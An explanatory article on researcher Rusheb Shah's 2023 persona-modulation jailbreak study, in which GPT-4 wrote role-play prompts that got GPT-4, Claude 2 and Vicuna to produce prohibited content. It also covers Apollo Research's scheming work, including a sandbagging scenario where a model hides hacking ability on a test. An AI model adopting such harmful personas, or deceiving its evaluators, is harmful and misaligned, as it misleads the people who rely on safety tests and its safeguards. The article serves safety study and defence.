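# Rusheb Shah on persona-modulation jailbreaks and evaluating scheming in language models

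## Rusheb Shah's research and the two risks it concerns

Rusheb Shah is an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Most of his published work is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it concerns two risks. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. In 2023 Shah and five co-authors got one language model to write prompts that made others drop their safeguards. The second is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the danger comes from the model itself, regardless of who is using it. Shah has co-authored work on scheming at Apollo.

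### Papers and posts

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) attacked chat models by steering them into playing characters willing to comply with harmful requests, a method called persona modulation. The attack is black-box, meaning it needs only a model's input and output text. Shah is listed first, but he, Quentin Feuillade–Montixi, Soroush Pour and Arush Tagade are marked as equal contributors, so the order is no reason to credit him with the idea or most of the work. The other two authors are Stephen Casper of MIT and Javier Rando of ETH Zurich. ARENA, a training programme for people entering technical AI safety, supported the project at the start and brought many of the authors together. An earlier version, *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation*, went to a workshop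 at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Shah also worked that year on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He is the second of eleven authors, after Ivanitskiy, on *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023), which describes a software package for producing mazes in formats that suit different kinds of network. In a follow-up study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues used the package to train small transformers, the type of network that underlies modern language models, on mazes written as text. They found that they could read the layout of a whole maze from a network's internal state at a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. They also found "adjacency heads", components that identify the squares one open step away from the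 current position. The layout became easier to read at about the points in training when performance jumped, which they took as suggestive but incomplete evidence that the networks rely on it. Shah is one of the study's twelve authors, but not one of the three marked as primary contributors.

By November 2024 Shah was at Apollo. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), published that month, sketches how a developer might argue from tests that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Shah is the tenth of its sixteen authors. He also co-authored *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), on scheming in leading models, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), on training against it.

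Shah's job has since changed. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an Apollo job advertisement with a deadline of 31 October 2025, lists him among the eleven members of the evaluations team, where members lead individual projects. In November 2026, Apollo's staff page, *About Apollo*, lists him as a Member of Technical Staff under "Infrastructure & Security".

Shah's views on AI safety have reached the public in co-authored papers. Co-authorship shows that he was willing to put his name to an argument, but it reveals very little about which sentences are his or how strongly he holds them, so the claims in these papers are best attributed to the authors as a group. He worked on misuse and then on scheming, but it would be guesswork to infer from this which risk he considers greater.

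### Apollo Research

Apollo started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that lets a new project operate under its legal status. According to the job advertisement, Apollo's main concern is loss of control, meaning harm that originates in the model rather than with people who misuse it. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and it reports that in 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major labs.

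In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a Public Benefit Corporation, a company that can make a profit but commits to a public purpose. It said it was responding to demand for its research and testing that it thought it could not meet at scale as a non-profit. The company raised seed money from investors and began to build products, including Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. To protect its mission, it reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders. The first of these seats is held by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was an independent author on the 2024 safety-case paper that Shah also co-wrote.

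Apollo now sells protection against some of the failures it studies, and customers buy more when the danger looks large. It also needs the goodwill of the labs whose models it tests, and they would presumably prefer the danger to look small. These conflicting interests are a reason to judge Apollo's findings on the experiments and arguments behind them.

Apollo Research's priorities have changed too. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations drop to second place behind what the company calls the "Science of Scheming", the study of how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks, shape a model's behaviour. Apollo says it made the change because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Shah's safety-case paper belongs to the older line of work centred on evaluations.

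### How chat models learn to refuse, and how jailbreaks get past it

Developers first pre-train a chat model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns patterns. The text includes a lot of material that could help someone do harm. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). If raters rate a polite refusal above a recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly.

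For years, OpenAI trained its models to either comply in full or refuse, depending on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposed a replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. During training, the new scheme penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A refusal can also earn that reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

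A companion article, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives a fireworks example in which a user asks for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge. The older o3 model treated the request as innocent and supplied the numbers, while GPT-5 declined to give specifics and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. The difference matters for attacks like the one Shah and his co-authors built, because a model that responds according to the user's apparent intentions is vulnerable to anyone who can make bad intentions look good. Training based on the content of the answer should, in principle, reduce that advantage, though the 2023 experiment came too early to test it.

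A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some are very simple. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code or in languages that are scarce in the training data, such as Swahili, and harmful tasks that the attacker splits into innocent-looking questions spread over several conversations. They add that many leading models had come to resist most of these methods by early 2026, but attackers kept finding new ones.

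Such tricks work partly because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and a model that refuses in plain English has not necessarily learned to refuse in Morse code. They also work because refusal training leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak usually only has to get around the habit of refusing. Other techniques target the knowledge itself, by filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" a subject, but they have problems of their own.

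### Misuse, misalignment and scheming

In a jailbreak, the harmful purpose comes from the user, and the model's safeguards fail to prevent the misuse. Misalignment is a problem with the model's own objectives. Balesni and colleagues define it as a discrepancy between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended.

It can arise without anybody intending it. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. The feedback used in training can also cause the problem. In a second experiment, training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers any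 more correct.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. A jailbroken model is doing something its developer did not want, and Bengio and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough (a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions) that the term could be stretched to cover jailbreaks. Balesni and colleagues tie the word to the system's objectives and set catastrophic misuse aside. They concede that many of their scenarios could also come about through human misuse or through people and AI systems working together, but they consider only cases where the AI system is the main actor. Their narrower usage is more helpful for comparing Shah's two subjects because it distinguishes harm sought by a person from harm sought by the AI system.

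Scheming is a special case of misalignment, and Balesni and colleagues set three conditions for it. The system's goals must differ from the intended ones, and it must conceal its goals and pursue them strategically, through multi-step plans. The coin-collecting agent meets only the first condition, since it hid nothing. By contrast, in one scenario in the safety-case paper, a model with very dangerous hacking abilities deliberately does badly on a hacking test, and its evaluators rate it a medium risk. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

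Definitions of "scheming" vary a little. Balesni and colleagues note that earlier writers reserved the word, and the related term "deceptive alignment", for a strategy that a model might follow during training. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues widened "scheming" to include a model that starts to scheme only after release, for instance because of something in the material it is working on. A more recent definition from Apollo Research, "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals", does not require a strategy. This could affect counts of scheming, since a model that tells a single clumsy lie to protect an unintended goal might meet Apollo's definition but not the 2024 one.

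It is useful to distinguish misuse from scheming because they require different defences. Against misuse, a company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Refusal training in particular relies on the model to side with the company against the user, which a company can't assume a scheming model will do. Closing a user's account doesn't stop a model that has its own reasons to misbehave, and such a model may behave well in tests to conceal its aims.

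### Capability and propensity

A locksmith can open most of the front doors in his street, but finding out whether he ever opens one uninvited takes a different kind of test. Giving him a lock and paying him to try hard would show what he can do. Somebody would have to watch him on an ordinary evening, preferably without his knowing, to learn what he tends to do.

AI researchers call these capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the short version: capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it "tends" to do. Loss of control requires both, as Bengio and colleagues point out, since a system that could undermine its overseers still has to be inclined to use the ability that way, or have someone direct it to. (Their report is not wholly independent of Apollo on this subject. Charlotte Stix, Apollo's governance chief and another signatory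 of the safety-case paper, led its chapter on loss of control.)

Measuring propensities is a newer field than measuring capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag to the lack of a formal model that handles tendencies as well as existing ones handle ability and difficulty. The paper proposes such a model and tests it on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. This result is encouraging but limited, because an introverted model has no reason to hide its introversion. Evaluators worry about a scheming model that notices it is being tested, since it would have every reason to hide its scheming.

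A model's propensities can also change with its prompts. To measure a model on one of the battery's traits, a tester uses system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to push it along a scale from −3 to +3, and scores the responses. In persona modulation, an attacker uses much the same method for harmful ends. The attack makes the model more likely to share knowledge it already has, so a model that almost never gives a harmful answer under ordinary prompts may still give many under hostile ones.

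## The 2023 experiment in which one model wrote jailbreaks for others

Earlier in 2023, Deshpande and colleagues had already used persona modulation to get toxic text out of ChatGPT by having it speak as famous people, though how well this worked depended on how toxic those people were in the model's training data. Shah and colleagues instead used invented characters, which an attacker can tailor to any purpose. Writing a successful attack by hand took them between one and four hours, so they wanted to know whether a language model could do the writing.

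The team credits one of its members, Quentin Feuillade–Montixi, with the prompt-engineering techniques behind persona modulation, and says its joint work was to automate them and run them at scale. Feuillade–Montixi has also worked at the evaluation organisation METR and done independent red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults before others do) for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How the attack worked

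The attacker chooses a category of forbidden content, such as disinformation, and a specific instruction within it. The attacker then thinks of a persona who would happily comply and writes a prompt that gets the target model to take on that persona. Writing this prompt is the slow step, because models generally decline to play a character who seems harmful.

Shah and colleagues chose the categories and used GPT-4 as the assistant model, which writes the attacks. They wrote one prompt by hand, itself a jailbreak, to make GPT-4 act as a research assistant for this purpose. GPT-4 then devised the personas and wrote the other prompts. In preliminary trials, the weaker GPT-3.5 generally failed at this job.

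The paper describes the method only in outline. Shah and his co-authors withheld the prompts and the details of how they made them, and told the organisations behind the target models about the findings before publishing. They wanted other researchers to know about the weakness without making the attack easy to copy. The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

For the main test, Shah and his coauthors listed 43 categories of content that model providers prohibit. The assistant model wrote one instruction for each category, five personas for each instruction and three prompts for each persona. They collected three responses to each prompt, which made 45 per category and 1,935 per target model. For comparison, they also gave each target model every instruction 20 times without a persona, which made 860 attempts per model.

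The researchers targeted GPT-4 first. They gave the same prompts to the openly available Vicuna-33B and Anthropic's Claude 2, so the results show whether an attack developed while experimenting with GPT-4 would work on other models. They left out the optional moderation filters that a company can place around a model. They also counted every response, whereas some jailbreak studies sample many responses and keep the best.

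That last choice makes the results more credible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much repeated sampling can inflate a success rate. They used 160 unmodified questions, with no jailbreak, from an earlier study that had found a 31% success rate against Llama 2 7B with one response per question. When they drew 50 responses per question at a setting that makes the output more random, and counted a success if any of the 50 qualified, the rate was 83%.

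### Results

The main measure was the harmful completion rate, the share of a model's responses that the study's classifier marked as harmful. It rose steeply for all three models.

| Target model | Without a persona | With a persona | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 42.25 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 59.63 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 35.69 |

(One sentence in the paper's results section swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its abstract and its table of rates both agree with the figures above.)

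The average rate across the three models was 46.48%, but rates varied widely by category. Promoting xenophobia had the highest rate, 96.30%, and supporting child labour, promoting disinformation campaigns and promoting sexism all exceeded 80%. The rate was 10.37% for spreading malware, 2.96% for encouraging theft and zero for promoting cannibalism. The attack was much better at getting models to voice repugnant opinions than at getting them to give practical help with crime, with exceptions such as tax evasion (67.41%).

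The models also differed within a category. Claude 2 gave harmful responses on body shaming 91.11% of the time and Vicuna 2.22%. On animal abuse, Vicuna had the highest rate of the three. All 45 responses in a category answer the same question, which limits what can be concluded from these figures. A low score for theft might mean that the models are well defended on theft, or that GPT-4 happened to write a weak question about it.

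Shah and colleagues also report that the jailbreaks succeeded in 36 of the 43 categories on all three models, and in 42 on at least one. They counted a category as a success on a model if the classifier flagged at least one of 45 responses. Three of the 36 categories depend on a single flagged response: advocating genocide for GPT-4, and body shaming and invasion of privacy for Vicuna. Since the classifier sometimes flags harmless text, those three are weak evidence.

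Generating 45 responses for a category took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. At that price, all 43 categories would cost less than $129 per target model.

### How far to trust the numbers

The paper reports that persona modulation made GPT-4's harmful responses 185 times more common. That multiple is very sensitive to small changes in the baseline, where 0.23% of 860 responses, or two responses, were flagged as harmful. The paper doesn't calculate this, but the multiple would have been about 122 with three flagged responses and about 365 with one. A standard 95% confidence interval for two events in 860 puts the multiple between roughly 50 and 1,500. The increase in percentage points is the better number to quote because it stays at about 42 whether the baseline count is one, two or three.

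A more serious question is whether the classifier was reliable. It was also GPT-4, so the same model wrote the attacks, was their first target and graded the results. Its grading instructions followed a template that Feuillade-Montixi had published in *PICT a zero-shot prompt template to automate evaluation*, which gives the grading model a role, a text and a criterion, and asks for a score or a yes-or-no answer. The classifier received each response and the name of its category, but not the question that had prompted it, and had to decide whether the response contained harmful content related to that category.

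To check the classifier, Shah and colleagues hand-labelled 300 randomly chosen responses from the baseline and attack runs, judging 120 harmful and 180 harmless. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, was 0.91. Its recall, the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, was 0.66. These figures imply that it caught 79 of the 120 harmful responses, missed 41, and raised 8 false alarms. Because the misses far outnumber the false alarms, the researchers call their results a lower bound.

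One can estimate how far above the bound the true figure lies, although the paper doesn't. Multiplying GPT-4's 42.48% by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the responses that the classifier missed:

42.48% × 0.91 / 0.66 ≈ 59%

This is rough, partly because precision depends on how common harmful responses are in the sample. If nearly all of them are harmful, even a poor classifier will raise few false alarms. The hand-labelled sample was 40% harmful, but the share may have been different among the responses from the attack on GPT-4. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction that avoids this problem by using the false-alarm rate among harmless responses, here 8 in 180, or 4.4%. The correction subtracts that rate from the share of responses flagged, then divides the result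 by the recall minus the same rate. It gives an estimate that 62% of the GPT-4 responses were harmful, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 72%. That interval is too narrow, because it treats 1,935 responses to 43 questions as independent.

The more careful formula is also flawed, since it gives an impossible rate of minus 7% for GPT-4's baseline. A false-alarm rate of 4.4% should have produced about 38 false alarms among the 860 baseline responses, but the classifier flagged only two responses in total. Evidently it seldom mistakes an ordinary harmless answer for a harmful one, so most of its false alarms must come from harmless answers given in character, which may have a nasty tone. If half of the 180 harmless responses in the sample came from baseline runs, the false-alarm rate for responses in character would be about 9%, and the corrected figure for GPT-4 would come back down to 59%.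 About 60% is a reasonable guess if one accepts the authors' labels as correct.

There is reason to be cautious about that. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared PICT and several other automatic graders with five hired raters, who scored 1,361 responses by how fully the jailbreak had worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, PICT's scores were on average 0.232 too high. Its yes-or-no format does not explain the error, since HarmBench, another yes-or-no classifier, averaged only 0.013 too high on the same responses. PICT's ranking of attacks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 also had a correlation of only 0.10 with the raters' ranking.

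PICT missed a third of the harmful responses in one study and exaggerated in the other, probably because the two sets of people were judging different things. Shah and colleagues looked for harmful content, while the raters looked for responses that would help someone who wanted to do harm. A sexist rant is harmful content, but it may be of little use. Souly and colleagues took their attacks from earlier papers and social media, so we can't simply subtract their 0.232 from the persona-modulation results. Still, the "lower bound" holds only for harmful content, and 42.48% could well be too high as a measure of useful help to a wrongdoer.

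Later work on grading suggests the same. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six graders other than PICT against human labels, and stressed the difference between producing harmful text and fulfilling a harmful request. On the larger of two datasets, the grader that broke each request into smaller questions scored 92.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. One that asked a model for a single overall verdict, as PICT does, scored 81.2%. PICT's F1 on its authors' labels was 76%, although scores on different data are only loosely comparable.

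### Was Claude 2 really the most vulnerable?

The classifier's errors matter more when one model is compared with another. Using the same classifier for all three targets relies on it erring in the same way on each, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls "judge-invariance". Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Two models each give harmful responses half of the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but its errors are more often false alarms on one and misses on the other. The measured rates are 60% and 46%.

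Claude 2 scored about 19 points higher than GPT-4, and errors of this kind could account for a good part of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar problem in another jailbreak study, whose judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. The attack also differed between models. GPT-4 and Vicuna received the persona as a system prompt, while Claude 2, which did not support system prompts, received it in the user's message. Claude 2 was clearly vulnerable, but it is less certain that it was the most vulnerable model tested.

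Shah and colleagues also compare their attack with an earlier one by Zou and colleagues, whose best success rates were 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They see their own 61% on Claude 2 as evidence that the model had never been especially robust, which seems fair, since one successful attack is enough to show that. They add that their attacks "may be more powerful", but the evidence for this is thin. The two studies used different questions and different criteria for success, and the earlier attack had the higher rate on GPT-4.

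### Mild questions and grave categories

Many of the instructions were much milder than the categories they stood for. Shah and co-authors admit this, giving the example of advocating genocide, for which GPT-4 produced a question about population control. GPT-4's safeguards stopped it from writing anything very explicit, even in its role as an assistant.

This problem has spoiled other studies. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden questions about political activities in an earlier benchmark, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. If a model answers a question that the policy allows, the study wrongly counts the answer as a successful attack.

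Shah and colleagues largely avoid that error because they scored the content of the answer and gave no credit for willingness to reply. The very low baseline rates confirm that the questions did not draw harmful answers by themselves. But the questions were mild, and GPT-4 could have answered many of them properly, so a baseline of 0.23% does not mean that it refused 99.77% of the time. The experiment mostly measured how often a model in character gave a vile answer to a question that a decent person could also answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would carry out an openly criminal request.

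### What a person could add

The researchers reported two main weaknesses in the automated attack. GPT-4 sometimes wrote personas that had little to do with the category, and the test scored only the target model's first response, whereas a real attacker could keep talking. They therefore tried a semi-automated version, in which a person corrects GPT-4's work at each stage and then chats with the target model.

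They report that the assisted attack could draw harmful responses for almost every instruction, including those where the automated attack had done badly, but they give no success rate. It took 10 to 30 minutes, which they describe as up to 25 times faster than working by hand. That figure compares the slowest manual attack with the fastest assisted one. Comparing the fastest of each, or the slowest of each, the assisted attack is still six to eight times faster.

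The paper's most alarming outputs, on making methamphetamine, building a bomb and laundering money, came from this version with a person in the loop. The abstract mentions them immediately before the 42.5% success rate of "these automated attacks", but that figure is not the rate at which GPT-4 gave out bomb instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures how often something happens from red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". The drug and bomb examples are existence proofs that a determined person could get such text out of GPT-4 in 2023.

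When the researchers announced the work on an online forum, a commenter asked whether anyone with relevant expertise had checked the drug and bomb instructions, and how they compared with what the same effort would turn up in a web search. The commenter also pointed out that most of the categories involve "promoting", "supporting" or "encouraging" something bad, and that the web is already full of such material. (In the paper's list, 33 of the 43 categories begin with one of those words.) The commenter had tested small open models and found them less useful than Wikipedia on bombs and drugs, but acknowledged that GPT-4 was far larger and might know more.

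The paper reports no such check. Its authors concede that a proper measure of harm would consider whether the information is hard to find with a search engine, and whether a model could automate the harmful act. Shah was equally frank in Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, where he said that "our attacks mainly show that we can get models to say things" their developers don't want them to say. (OpenAI declined to comment for that article, and Anthropic and the Vicuna team had not replied by the time it appeared.)

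Jailbroken answers can contain surprisingly little useful information, so the commenter's question was a good one. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The original paper had printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full responses that Souly and colleagues obtained gave only general advice to plan the device, gather materials and put the pieces together. In broader tests, they found that the attacks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make models less competent. Persona modulation may have this problem less than most attacks, since it uses plain English and, like the strongest attacks in their study, has a language model do the persuading. But nobody has shown that the 2023 outputs would have worked.

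All of these results come from 2023 models. The experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Anthropic retired Claude 2 on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*.

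## The jailbreak paper's warnings and the later evidence

Shah and colleagues meant their conclusions to apply to later models, not only the three they attacked. They thought cheap automated attacks would keep getting past safety training and would become more dangerous as models improved. They also hoped defenders could make good use of the same attacks. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all of this, but it comes mostly from tests on weapons and hacking, and much less from tests on the bigotry and propaganda that persona modulation was best at producing.

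### Safeguards and the arms race

Shah and colleagues mainly argued that safeguards stopped naive misuse but left a model's worst behaviour easy to elicit. Companies patched each jailbreak as it appeared, and attackers adapted. The paper's example was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a popular persona prompt for ChatGPT that had already gone through 11 versions. Shah told Scientific American that reducing the problem to zero was "probably unrealistic", and that the question was how close to zero developers could get.

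Some AI systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two years of government testing, including searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. The institute found one in every system it tested, but the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

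Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Davies (2025) gave the same institute's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The seven-hour figure is therefore no reason to think that newer models resist persona modulation on the subjects where that method worked best.

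Some of the new layers are classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They should help against personas in particular, because a classifier doesn't take on the role, such as a propagandist, that a prompt assigns to the model. Anthropic trained its "Constitutional Classifiers" on synthetic examples and invited outsiders to break them. VentureBeat reported that in one trial nearly 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for a $15,000 reward. Anthropic says its bug-bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions.

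*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's account of its second-generation classifiers, reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. It also reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a strong result, but an attack that got several of the eight answers would still have counted as a failure. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

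In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI compared companies' defences against jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public jailbreaks and including persona prompts, and combined them into fixed attacks on four leading models. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which ranged from biological weapons to hacking.

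| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. It applies only to this kind of search, which excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers. With that caveat, "cheap reach" still accurately described two leading models in mid-2026 but no longer fit the other two, at least for weapons and hacking.

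The arms race has also continued much as the 2023 paper described it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public prompts they collected because they expected that companies had patched the exact wording but that the underlying mechanism would still work. Repairs can also be limited to one area. For example, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

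Mike Katell, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in the 2023 study, predicted in Scientific American that at least a few companies would tire of the effort. The gap in FAR.AI's results fits his prediction, although the companies with weaker safeguards may never have made the effort.

### Whether stronger models write stronger attacks

Shah and colleagues inferred that more advanced models might enable worse attacks, because GPT-4 succeeded at writing persona prompts and GPT-3.5 generally failed. A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the idea on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 models, so that refusals to help wouldn't distort the results, and had these models carry out four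 existing attacks that imitate human persuasion.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning (rank correlation above 0.84). Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the test, such as psychology, than with scores in science and engineering, which makes sense if jailbreaking is largely persuasion. The study counted the best of up to 25 attempts, which inflates the success rates but should distort the ranking of attackers less, so the results still support the hunch in the 2023 paper.

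Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable targets were harder to break, and that success rates dropped sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. If that is right, a stronger attacker mainly threatens models already in use, and human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them.

The evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on another test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models from their trend for targets because the models were much more resistant than their scores predicted, and they favour heavy safety tuning as the explanation.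 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both leading models, but random combinations of known tricks broke them. A developer would be unwise to rely on general intelligence to protect its next model.

### APIs and open weights

Shah and colleagues warned about both API access and open weights. An API lets outside programs send requests to a model that the developer hosts, whereas open weights are a model's parameters, published for anyone to download and alter. The researchers had needed only API access to GPT-4 to write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models.

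Open-weight models now look much harder to safeguard than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can cheaply remove refusal training and turn off any monitoring, and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In the Panfilov study, removing safety training from 22 models was only a preliminary step. Vicuna, the one open model in the 2023 experiment, gave the fewest harmful responses under attack, but the experiment tested only prompts, and someone who has the weights can remove the refusal training instead.

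A developer that keeps its model behind an API can filter, monitor and repair it. This protection is temporary, because open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones, according to outside data the institute cited in 2025. The institute argues that safeguards on the leading models are still worth having, because they give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. API access also carries risks when customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or use it without some safeguards.

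### Attacks as a tool for defenders

Shah and colleagues defended their work by arguing that people have to find problems before they can fix them, and that it is better to find them through research than through failures in deployment. They expected cheap automated attacks to allow red-teaming on a larger scale. Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London said in DailyAI's *Study reveals new techniques for jailbreaking language models* (2023) that the research created no new problems, but "it certainly streamlines attacks".

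FAR.AI's project is a good example of the defensive use. The group ran several hundred thousand prompts with its toolkit and gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts. Random search also showed fairly well where the defences were weak. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok and Gemini, its success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the expert-guided attacks. Some agreement was likely because the experts drew on the same building blocks, but their attacks were much more successful in the same weak areas.

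Timm and colleagues say that the defences their minimum standard calls for are publicly described and already in use at other companies, so finding faults was not the main obstacle to protecting the two weaker models. They recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses. All of this evidence comes from outside testers, and it doesn't show how much developers gain from running automated attacks on their own models before release.

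### Why personas work

Soroush Pour, a co-author of the 2023 paper, told Scientific American that impersonation "is a very core thing that these models do", which helps explain why developers can't simply remove the ability. Arush Tagade, quoted by DailyAI, offered a conjecture about why harmful personas are so easy to evoke. He suggested that when developers force a model to be a good persona, it implicitly learns what a bad one is, which makes the bad one easy to bring out. He added that this was not an academic finding, only something his experiments seemed to support.

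Later research supports his view that a bad persona exists, but suggests that it comes from somewhere else. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied why a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad car advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misbehaving models made them behave better.

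The same feature responds to jailbreaks, most strongly to those that use a persona. The study cites the 2023 paper for this category. The feature's peak activity separated persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on a version of GPT-4o that had not yet been trained as an assistant. In that version, the feature responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters.

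In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in four open-weight models, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Models seem to pick up the bad persona from human writing before anyone teaches them the good one. Tagade could still be right in a weaker sense, if training the good persona makes the bad one easier to bring out. Showing that would require comparing how readily the same model adopts the bad persona before and after assistant training.

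Harmful fine-tuning may work by promoting a villainous persona, but this is not certain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that it damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart, and proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep each character's questionnaire answers unchanged. If the assistant still became misaligned, a general collapse could not be the whole explanation.

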